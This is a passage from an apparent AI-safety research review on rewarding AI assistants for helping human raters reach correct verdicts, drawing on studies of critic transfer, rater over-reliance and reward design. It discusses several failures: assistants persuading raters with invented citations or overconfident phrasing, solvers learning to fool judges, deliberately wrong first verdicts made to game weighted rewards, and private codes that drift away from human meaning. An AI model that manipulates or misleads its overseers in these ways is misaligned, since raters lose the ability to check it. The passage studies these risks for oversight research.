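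The persuasion and accuracy versions also differ in more than their objective. The persuasion version evolves single prompts, and the prompt writer is asked to be persuasive, while the accuracy version evolves pairs of prompts, and the prompt writer is asked for truth-seeking.

A small gap between accuracy on training questions and on new ones is not valuable in itself, since a debater that leads the judge to 60% accuracy on both is worse than one that leads it to 90% on training questions and 80% on new ones. The more useful finding is that the persuasion goal often produced verdicts on new questions at least as accurate as those produced by the accuracy goal. In one setting, with the 7B model and 10 questions, higher-rated persuasion prompts led to more accurate verdicts on new questions (a correlation of 0.89), though including deliberately bad prompts makes a high correlation easier to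 get.

The results show that a handful of labelled questions is too few for selecting assistance by verdict accuracy. With 100 questions, selecting for persuasion beat selecting for accuracy by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, but did worse for the middle-sized one. These results are weak evidence about training a model's weights on thousands of labels. Persuasion also had a drawback in the 7B run with 100 questions, where deceptive prompts overtook the logical ones in the last two generations. For this reason, Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion alone and suggest combining it with accuracy.

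### When the judge's mistakes generalize

Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in August 2026 when they trained a model's weights on competition mathematics. They trained on half of their problems and validated on the other half. The gap between training reward and validation reward was much larger when the reward came from the answer key than when it came from a judge's votes, with or without a critic. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap grew a lot with the answer key but only a little with the judge alone.

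They don't know why, but suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one. A solver that learns to imitate an approving judge can use that trick on any problem. If so, the small gap is partly a cause for concern, because it was the ability to fool the judge that carried over so well. A few exploitable training problems could then affect a model's behaviour on many others.

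The answer key produced the highest accuracy on the validation problems despite its larger gap. Also, one gap compares correct answers, while the other compares the judge's approval. Neither gap comes from a critic rewarded for the judge reaching the correct verdict, so the finding doesn't show how well such a critic would generalize.

### New subjects

The clearest results on new subjects come from the two methods that reward a model for how its wording affects a reader. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained LACIE on trivia and then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Other models scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness.

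| Mistral-7B | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 99% |
| Trained on correctness only | 39% | 97% |
| LACIE | 55% | 90% |

An answer such as "I don't know" is truthful but generally counts as uninformative, so declining to answer could explain some of the gain, but not all of it. Only 10% of LACIE's answers were uninformative, so at least 45% must have been both truthful and informative, compared with at most 39% for the model trained on correctness alone. The model made fewer false statements on a new kind of question, but no listener judged these answers, so the test doesn't show whether readers would reach more correct verdicts.

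Band and colleagues trained their model on trivia and tested it on Jeopardy! questions, science exams and biomedical questions written by experts. Most of these tests included a reader, which was always Claude because the researchers used people only for the trivia questions. The reader made better-calibrated forecasts with this model's paragraphs than with those from the model trained with an own-answer reward, and its accuracy was similar or better.

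The model also wrote short biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on. Claude split each biography into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The model trained on the reader's forecasts was more accurate and better calibrated than one trained only to imitate summaries that expressed levels of confidence. The comparison is fair because both models had learned to include them.

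The comparison with the own-answer model is harder to interpret, because the models that expressed confidence tended to make vaguer claims, which are more often right. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the own-answer model gave a year for each career move. The model that expressed confidence wrote, with 50% confidence, that Byrne had designed cars for "teams like Williams, Benetton, and Lotus".

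These results may be weak evidence about critiques. A model that has learned to notice when it is guessing can use that ability on any subject, even one it knows poorly, but pointing out an error in a biomedical argument also requires knowing the biology.

OpenAI's CriticGPT is the main example of a critic being used on kinds of task other than those it mostly trained on. It trained mostly on code, but its critiques also led contractors to mark down "flawless" ChatGPT answers, most of which weren't about code. McAleese and colleagues improved the results by prioritizing answers whose critiques had a high reward-model score, since these critiques were more likely to identify a real problem and less likely to invent one. But the reward model had also trained on ordinary ChatGPT data, so such tasks weren't new to it. The researchers report no comparison with an untrained critic, so we can't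 tell how much of the benefit came from training on code.

A more recent experiment does include untrained critics. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trained critics on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and rewarded them when the model they advised succeeded. The researchers then tested the critics on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and on a third set, DeepDive. They trained one critic in each of two settings, "wiki" and "attached", and tested both with two advised models.

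The wiki critic raised the average success rate in all six combinations of model and task, and the attached critic did so in five. With Qwen3.8-27B, the wiki critic raised success from 50.3% to 58.1% on the shop tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on the airline tasks. On DeepDive, the wiki critic made little difference, while the attached critic lowered success from 48.8% to 44.5%. Critics that were only prompted were less dependable. With the other advised model, a prompted Kimi K3 lowered success on the shop tasks from 44.7% to 40.3%.

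These results are good evidence that advice can transfer to quite different tasks, though the airline set had only 20 tasks and the shop set 40. The advised model acted on the advice and didn't have to judge whether an existing answer was right, so a critic that helps it might not help a rater.

Gambashidze and colleagues came closer to rewarding a reader's verdict. They rewarded their model for choosing the image that people preferred, and gave it at most half as much for leading the frozen listener to that image. They trained on pictures made by early versions of Stable Diffusion. On ImageReward, a test of pictures from similar generators, the listener raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 67.4%. On pictures from newer generators, such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney v6, it raised accuracy from 72% to 76%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points.

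They then replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking." The model trained without a listener still scored 73%, so its written reasoning had no measurable effect on its score. The model trained with the listener fell from 76% to 70%. The listener reward evidently made the model's choices depend on its reasoning, which may be why it did better on unfamiliar pictures. The reward also slightly reduced how often the answer contradicted the reasoning, from 10.1% to 8.3%.

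This is the most direct evidence that rewarding a model when its listener chooses correctly can help the model generalize. But the test scored the trained model's own choices, not the listener's, and the listener was another model. The labels also defined the "correct" picture as the one most voters preferred.

### Is checking one skill?

One argument for transfer is that checking looks similar across many subjects. A reviewer compares a claim with its source, repeats a calculation, looks for a counterexample or asks what is missing. An assistant that learns these habits on programs and mathematics could use them on a policy proposal. Training on several subjects should also discourage tricks that work in only one. The MuSiQue critics' success on customer-service tasks fits this argument.

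The main objection is that tasks tend to have labels because their errors are easy to establish, such as a failed test or a wrong number, so labelled tasks are not a random sample of all tasks. A code critic may learn to look for an input that crashes the program, but a policy proposal has no such input, and its worst fault may be a missing consideration or a wrong forecast that will look reasonable for years. Kenton and colleagues also expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones in subjects without a clear standard of truth.

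Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization, in which models learn from easy problems and are tested on harder ones, support parts of both views. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model trained on its own solutions to grade-school problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, rose from 45.5% to 51.2% when the researchers kept only solutions whose reasoning passed several automatic checks. Accuracy levelled off at around 47% when they checked only the final answers, and fell to 41.4% when they checked nothing.

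Good reasoning on easy problems therefore did help with harder ones. But the gains were largest in algebra and number theory, and smaller in geometry and combinatorics, where checking arithmetic catches fewer errors. What was learned carried over best to subjects where the original check was still useful, as expected if the objection is right.

A model trained on easy examples can also learn the wrong feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested easy-to-hard methods and methods that use no labels, and found that all of them became less accurate when the data had a conspicuous feature other than the one requested. When the task was to label online comments as sexually explicit or not, the labels from all but one method matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better. An assistant trained to lead raters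 to the correct answer could similarly learn to lead them to an answer with some feature that correct answers usually have, such as sounding the most expert.

An assistant that performs perfectly on every labelled task could have learned to lead the rater either to the correct verdict or to the verdict that the label writers would record. These two rules earn the same reward wherever the labels are right, and they lead to different verdicts only on questions that the label writers would get wrong. Hidden labels from the same people can't show which rule the assistant learned.

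Some evidence also suggests that recognizing an error and explaining it are separate skills, even within one subject. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. This result weakens the idea of a single checking skill, but suggests that a critic could help on new tasks where a classifier trained on the same labels fails.

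### Training directly on tasks without answers

Developers can avoid the transfer problem by training critics on open-ended tasks from the start. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) did this for creative writing and research reports. A large model scored whether each critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it and whether that part of the text improved, and that score was the critic's reward.

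Before the writer was trained, the critiques raised its average score on a writing benchmark by 2.78 points out of 100. Revising without a critique raised it by 0.97, and revising with a critique of a different text raised it by 0.55, so most of the gain came from comments specific to the text. The critics also helped writers they hadn't trained with. After further training on revised texts, a Qwen3-8B writer improved by 3.63 points with a critic trained for it, and by 2.29 with a critic trained for a smaller Llama model.

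A drawback of this approach is that the reward again depends on a judge's approval. A second judge from another company picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, and people preferred the trained writer's texts to the original's in 42 of 50 comparisons. These findings make it less likely that the results reflect the quirks of a single judge, but they don't rule out mistakes that both judges and people share.

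### An experiment that would help decide

No published experiment has trained an assistant on raters' correct verdicts in one subject and then measured people's verdicts in another. Shu and colleagues repeated their procedure on political speeches but trained a new assistant for the speeches.

A useful experiment would train assistants on mathematics and programming, then test them on medicine, science and long documents whose labels the researchers had hidden. It would sort the test questions by how hard they are to check, measured by how long experts need to reach agreement. People who took no part in the training would judge the answers under five conditions:

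- without help
- with critiques from an assistant trained on verdict accuracy
- with critiques from an assistant trained on approval
- with only the verdict of a classifier trained on the same labels
- with critiques written for other answers, as in Kim and colleagues' test

To distinguish following the truth from following the label writers, researchers could have non-experts label part of the training set, then record where experts disagree with their labels. The test set would include new questions on which non-experts make the same mistakes.

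| Measurement | If checking skills transfer | If the assistant learned habits that suit the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of critiques on harder-to-check questions | shrinks slowly | disappears or becomes harmful |
| Critiques compared with the classifier's verdict | critiques help more | critiques help no more |

| Questions that non-experts get wrong | Rater's verdict |
|---|---|
| The assistant learned to follow the truth | matches the experts |
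| The assistant learned to follow the label writers | repeats the non-experts' mistake |

If critiques continued to help about as much when questions became harder to check, developers would have some reason to expect critiques to help on questions that nobody can check. If the benefit fell to zero while experts could still agree on the answers, developers would have little reason to expect critiques to help on even harder questions.

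With three levels of difficulty and five conditions, the experiment has 15 groups. Detecting a 5-point change in an assistant's benefit between levels takes about 2,180 verdicts per group, twice as many as comparing two assistants at a single level. At ten minutes per verdict, the 15 groups would take 5,450 hours, roughly a tenth of what a single training run with human raters would need.

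## Do more correct verdicts mean that raters are judging better?

Raters can get more verdicts right without judging any better. Suppose an assistant is right about 90% of the answers it reviews, while the rater alone is right about 75%. The assistant could write only "this is correct, trust me" or "this is wrong, trust me", without explanation. If the rater always agrees, the rater's accuracy rises to 90% and the assistant earns a higher reward, but the rater adds nothing and repeats all of the assistant's errors.

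Suppose the assistant showed evidence instead. The rater misreads some of it but catches most of the assistant's errors. For 100 answers, the results might be:

| Message | Correct verdicts where the assistant is right (out of 90) | Correct verdicts where the assistant is wrong (out of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| Bare verdict | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Checkable evidence | 80 | 7 | 87 |

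The reward favours the bare verdict. Suppose developers then use the assistant on harder tasks, where it is right only 60% of the time, and the rater's success rate within each column stays the same. The rater would be right 60% of the time with bare verdicts, 70% alone and 81% with evidence.

Let q₁ be the rater's accuracy on items the assistant gets right, and q₀ the rater's accuracy on items it gets wrong. If the assistant is right on a share p of the items, the rater's overall accuracy is

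p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀.

A rater who defers completely to the assistant has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0. As the assistant improves, q₀ has less effect on verdict accuracy, so a reward for verdict accuracy gives less incentive to help the rater catch errors.

If the assistant will only face tasks on which it is reliably 90% accurate, it is reasonable for the rater to defer to it, but then the developer may as well drop the rater. A rater is most useful for catching errors that the developer didn't foresee, and q₀ measures how well the rater does this.

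### Why raters go along with the assistant

Deferring can pay off even for a rater who would do better alone. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task. A correct outcome earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task costs λ in effort. The person does best on average by accepting whenever

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ / (γ + β).

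With γ = β = 1 and λ = 0.2, the last term is 0.1. A person who would be right 80% of the time should then accept an answer that has only a 72% chance of being right.

Deference may also partly explain why, in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching trial, people who could chat with a model did better on exam questions than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the trial's transcripts. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The researchers suggest that participants could have produced this pattern by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. Hard questions also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that participants used this strategy.

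Raters can outscore both the model and their own unassisted work without evaluating any arguments, by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 20 of those and on 50 of the other 70. The person would score 80 with this strategy, compared with 70 for the model alone. If a stronger model were also right on all 30, the person would contribute nothing.

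### Fewer corrections from assisted raters

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured q₀ and q₁ on tasks related to AI oversight. In July and August 2026, they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI model's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The verdict on each item was the most common answer among three raters. Some worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of help:

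- **A list of answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale.
- **Smaller questions.** Gemini 3 Flash split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

The table compares raters working alone with raters who had each kind of help. The figures in the second row are derived from other percentages that Shi and colleagues report.

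| Raters' accuracy | List of answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got right (q₁) | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| Items the model got wrong (q₀) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but assisted raters caught far fewer errors. On the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet got wrong, raters working alone were right about 500 times and raters with the list about 280 times. When a robot's plan was unsafe, raters working alone gave the correct verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

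One deception item shows how this can happen. A user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted "my demographic trend", and the AI's answer presumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI said it had no information on that. All three unassisted raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's list offered both verdicts, but two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive". Sonnet had given that verdict a 95% chance of being right, but the raters couldn't see this, so Sonnet's rationale may have persuaded them. Across the deception dataset, when the answer Sonnet rated most likely was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one.

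Splitting the task into smaller questions could steer raters just as firmly. In one item, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a user worried about the effect of streaming on art. Gemini supplied both the questions and the answers, including which reply was better overall, so the raters appeared to be reasoning step by step but were following Gemini's steps. All three assisted raters agreed with Gemini, while all three unassisted raters had chosen the reply that the original user preferred.

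Under a verdict-accuracy reward, the smaller questions would count as a 2-point improvement. But a perfect referee, able to pick whichever of Gemini and the raters was right on each item, would score 76.6% with unassisted raters and only about 71% with assisted ones. Nobody has such a referee. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of setting one up, and even when they picked the best rule for each after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Much of the value of the lost corrections is therefore only potential for now.

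The raters were not randomly assigned to the different kinds of help, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. The researchers also classified items by each model's separate benchmark answer, which could differ from the advice raters saw. Still, both kinds of help produced the same large shift, and nobody had trained either assistant to change raters' verdicts. Rewarding assistants for correct verdicts could strengthen raters' existing habit of deferring to them.

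### Showing evidence without a conclusion

A team at Google DeepMind found a kind of help that avoided this problem. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the fact-checking assistant that Bridgers had described in 2024. The assistant splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and labels the sentence accurate or inaccurate. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users, its labels were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

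The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the assistant's labels for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the assistant's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 hard sentences. The 45% in the last row follows from the other figures.

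| What raters saw | All 280 | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and labels | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Reasoning and labels raised raters' accuracy most when the assistant was right but lowered it greatly when the assistant was wrong, even though raters were warned that this help could be misleading. Adding a confidence score didn't prevent the drop. A label with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance, while the drop with a label alone fell just short of statistical significance. Only search results and quotations raised accuracy when the assistant was right without lowering it when the assistant was wrong. Some of those quotations may have been sound even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them.

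Jain and colleagues also tried showing raters two full outputs that argued for opposite labels. This caused no over-reliance, but raters did no better than they did alone, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it. Paying raters for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance. When raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right, those who saw reasoning and labels still did significantly worse on cases the assistant got wrong than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

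In the final test, the researchers collected enough verdicts to take majority votes from raters who saw search results and quotations. Combining these votes with the assistant's confident labels gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the study. Part of the rise from 89.3% may come from practice, because some of these raters had taken part before. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

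Practice did change the results. When the researchers tested the same pool of raters again, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. On the hard sentences, the full output with labels and confidence lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. An assistant trained on beginners' verdicts could therefore hinder them as they gain experience.

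### When checking makes raters more confident in errors

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could correct an AI's answer if they had much longer to investigate it. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they gave a probability for each option, saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their final probabilities. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

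GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants who were given its research questions finished with 73% accuracy and those who weren't finished with 74%, so neither group did better than a person would have by copying every GPT-4 answer. Experts who reviewed the items GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

Online research increased participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants said they found nothing to contradict the AI. One who was struggling with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

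People can reasonably become slightly more confident in an answer when a search finds nothing to contradict it. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing wrong, the chance rises to 81%. But other searches should expose errors and sharply reduce confidence. If people in the study had weighed the evidence correctly, their confidence in the AI's answer, measured in log odds and averaged over all the wrong answers, should have fallen, but it rose.

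People used some judgment, since they moved further towards right answers than wrong ones. The questions were also very hard for non-experts, and GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of them. Still, even with 20 minutes of research, far more than most raters get, people were not a reliable check on the model.

In an earlier experiment, 192 people answered similar questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the assisted participants were right 69% of the time. Participants who also saw arguments for both options reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with simply deferring to the model, and the methods in both experiments failed that test.

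### Paying for the gain over the unassisted rater

A developer could try to discourage deference by changing the reward. One option is to pay only for the gain over what the rater would have done alone. Another is the balanced score, which is the average of q₁ and q₀, so that the assistant's errors count as much in total as its correct answers. For the 100 answers at the start of the section, the scores are:

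| Message | Accuracy | Gain | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0 | 68% |
| Bare verdict | 90% | +15 | 50% |
| Checkable evidence | 87% | +12 | 79% |

The gain still favours the bare verdict, because subtracting the same baseline from every message leaves their ranking unchanged.

The gain can still help explain why assistance falls short. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses it as the value of the AI's information beyond what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that information badly. A gain near zero could therefore mean that a message contains nothing new or that raters misuse it. In Jain and colleagues' study, the full output contained the same kind of evidence as the quotations but produced a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 6 for the quotations. This looks like misuse, although the difference in gains could be due to chance.

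A developer could also subtract the assistant's own accuracy, so that the assistant gets no reward when the rater simply defers to it. If the assistant's verdict is fixed in advance, this has the same limitation as subtracting the rater's own accuracy. Otherwise, the assistant can increase its reward by stating a worse verdict and then guiding the rater to the right one.

### Giving more weight to the assistant's errors

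The balanced score reverses the ranking. In the example, it gives each of the assistant's 10 errors nine times the weight of each item the assistant got right. A rater who always defers to the assistant scores exactly 50% on this measure, however accurate the assistant is.

The balanced score would also change which help gets rewarded in the real studies. On the 280 hard sentences, the assistant's full output scores higher than no help on ordinary accuracy (69.8% against 67.3%) but slightly lower on the balanced score (about 65% against 66%). Search results and quotations come first on both measures, with a balanced score of about 72%. In Shi and colleagues' study, the smaller questions raised accuracy by 2 points but lowered the balanced score by about 1.5.

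The weight must not be too large. A rater who always chooses the opposite of the assistant's first verdict gets none of the 90 items the assistant first judged correctly and all 10 of the others, which also gives a balanced score of 50%. If the weight is above 9 and the rater believes everything the assistant says, the assistant would earn more by always arguing against its own first view. In general, this happens when the weight exceeds p / (1 − p), where p is the share of items the assistant first judges correctly.

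If the model in training supplies the assistant's first view, it could give a wrong one on purpose to make the item count for more. Using a frozen copy of the model prevents this, but the copy's errors gradually stop matching those of the model in training. The assistant may then learn the right answers to the heavily weighted items and go back to asking the rater to trust it.

Extra weight on disagreements also magnifies the effect of wrong labels. Suppose 2 of the 90 items that the assistant got right have wrong labels. The developer would then count 12 errors, including 2 that are not really errors, and give each nine times the weight of an ordinary item. On those two, the assistant would earn a large reward for talking the rater out of a correct verdict.

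Developers could choose the weights more precisely if raters gave an answer before seeing any help. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses such first answers to separate four cases:

| First answer | Advice | Rater keeps the answer | Rater changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

A bonus for correct self-reliance would penalize an assistant that talks raters out of correct verdicts. But it would miss cases where the rater and the assistant both start out wrong and the evidence leads the rater to the correct verdict. The table leaves out these cases because nobody can tell whether the rater relied on the advice when it matched the rater's first answer.

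### Forbidding the assistant to state a verdict

Jain and colleagues' results make a ban on verdicts look promising, but it would be hard to enforce because an assistant can reveal its verdict without stating it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found this problem in a test of explanations. A language model reads explanations of a classifier's decisions and then predicts new ones, such as the profession the classifier will assign to a short biography. To stop the model from relying on its own knowledge, the test replaces the names of the professions with labels such as "Class_0". An explanation that simply linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon" outscored all the other concept-based methods they tested, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. They note that banning the class names wouldn't fully solve the problem, because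 a synonym could give the same clue.

A developer could measure such clues and penalize them. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had one model explain its answers and a second model guess those answers, with and without seeing the task. If the reader can guess the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation leaks it. One version of their reward, adapted here to verdicts, is

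α × P(correct verdict | task and message) − (1 − α) × P(correct verdict | message alone).

With α = 0.8, three messages about a faulty program might score as follows:

| Message | With the program | Message alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is wrong, trust me" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| "It returns 0 for an empty list instead of an error" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| "Try an empty list" | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

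The penalty now ranks the bare verdict last, but it also ranks the clearest critique below a hint. Hase and colleagues don't consider leaking a fault in itself, because good explanations usually leak the answer. They estimate that human-written explanations did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Training with a similar penalty reduced one model's leaking rate only from 85.6% to 75.2%. Of the four models they trained this way, only one showed a statistically significant improvement in their overall measure of explanation quality.

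Even the hint can reveal the assistant's verdict. If the assistant suggests a test only when a program is faulty, raters may learn to reject every program that comes with a suggestion, without running the test. Quotations can also reveal the assistant's conclusion if it shows only those that support it. Jain and colleagues trained their fact-checker to imitate people's work, so it had no incentive to choose quotations for their effect on the rater. Rewarding an assistant when the rater reaches the correct verdict would create that incentive.

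## Does the reward also pay for manipulating raters toward true conclusions?

A verdict-accuracy reward depends only on whether the rater reaches the right verdict, so an assistant that chooses quotations for their persuasive effect can still earn it. Suppose an answer is right, and 85% of raters accept it when the assistant gives a sound proof, while 95% accept it when the assistant cites a textbook that doesn't exist. Training would then favour the false citation over the proof.

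The verdict-accuracy reward does remove one reason to deceive. An approval reward reinforces citing the invented textbook even when the answer is wrong, while a verdict-accuracy reward reinforces it only when the answer is right. But a rater who accepts a right answer because of the textbook also believes that the textbook exists, and the reward does nothing to discourage creating that false belief.

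### What counts as manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines rationally persuasive output as output likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output convinces people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. By these definitions, the proof is rational persuasion and the invented textbook is manipulation. Many real messages mix the two. The paper's example is a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise while shaming the client about their body.

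Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with some cases. For example, nagging is manipulative but hardly hidden, and graphic warnings about smoking appeal to emotion without seeming manipulative. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover everything people call manipulation.

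The choice of definition matters most when the conclusion is true. Massimo Renzo's definition of manipulation includes getting someone to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason, so it would cover the invented textbook. Anne Barnhill's requires influence that is typically or probably not in the person's interest, so a trick that earns a rater a bonus for accuracy might not qualify. On Michael Klenk's account, a manipulator is careless about whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the person influenced. A verdict-accuracy reward also leaves this out, because it depends on a message's effect and not on how the message worked.

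Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish four elements that a definition of manipulation by AI may include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence something if doing so can raise its reward. Here the assistant's message changes the rater's beliefs, the beliefs determine the verdict, and the verdict determines the reward. The assistant therefore has an incentive to change the rater's beliefs by whatever means work. Any reward for successful teaching creates the same incentive. However, an incentive doesn't guarantee that training will produce the behaviour.

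*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harm in the process of manipulation, which undermines a person's reasoning, from the harm in its outcome, such as a belief or action that goes against the person's interests. Rewarding correct verdicts discourages one harmful outcome, a wrong verdict, but does not penalize a harmful process.

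### What LACIE's model learned to sound like

LACIE shows how a reward can encourage a way of speaking. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had their simulated listener judge trivia answers by phrasing alone, so the listener had no basis for preferring a true explanation to an invented one.

When asked which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the untrained model answered December and claimed to remember reading about the event in school. The trained model also answered December, with 100% confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Its confident answers often stressed how easy or obvious the question was. The researchers worry that users may find this annoying. It may also put some pressure on users to agree, since rejecting the answer means doubting something the model has just called obvious.

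When the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand, they recorded the details the trained model added but didn't check whether those details were true. They warn that language models often invent such details, including personal memories of seeing a film in the theatre. The human test therefore can't show whether true or invented details helped people judge the answers.

### Messages that only the listener understands

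Rewarding a speaker for its listener's success can also change what words mean. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a speaker model sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener model has to pick out the scene described. The two models learn together, and both earn a reward if the listener chooses correctly, so this is a small-scale version of a verdict-accuracy reward. After training, the researchers gave the speakers' messages to people. The results below are for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

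| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to write captions | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then listener's success | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| Listener's success only, from scratch | 98% | 50% |

The speaker that scored best with its own listener was useless to people. It had never seen human language, so it is unsurprising that it used a code. The speaker in the second row is more worrying, because it started with ordinary English and ended up writing strings such as "it is camping camping".

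Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the messages stop being grammatical. In semantic drift, words change meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is the hardest to detect, because the listener can interpret a fluent, true sentence differently from how a person would.

To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let a speaker model choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. When only the part that chose the caption learned from the reward, the listener model picked the right scene 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When the image-processing parts of both models also learned from the reward, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so people could only guess, yet the listener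 picked the right one. The caption had apparently taken on a further meaning for the two models, perhaps that the hat was yellow or the picture was darker.

A listener that doesn't learn can't develop such an agreement with a speaker. When the researchers trained speakers against a fixed listener that had learned from human captions, people's success rose from 69% to 75% with the speaker that had the penalty, but fell from 71% to 68% with another. A speaker can still learn a fixed listener's quirks. Human raters aren't fixed, and those who work with one assistant for months could learn that a certain opening phrase means "reject", which would raise their accuracy without making the assistant any clearer to a newcomer.

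A related problem appears in work on getting AI systems to report the information they have. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a model that predicts what a camera will show and may have information that somebody has tampered with the camera. The problem is how to train such a model to report facts that the camera doesn't show. One family of proposals trains the part that answers questions, called the reporter, to be useful to another AI. In *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human*, a prize-winning proposal co-written by Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, a second model has to make predictions from the reporter's answers. If the reporter gives only the answers a person would expect, the second model gets less information and its predictions get worse.

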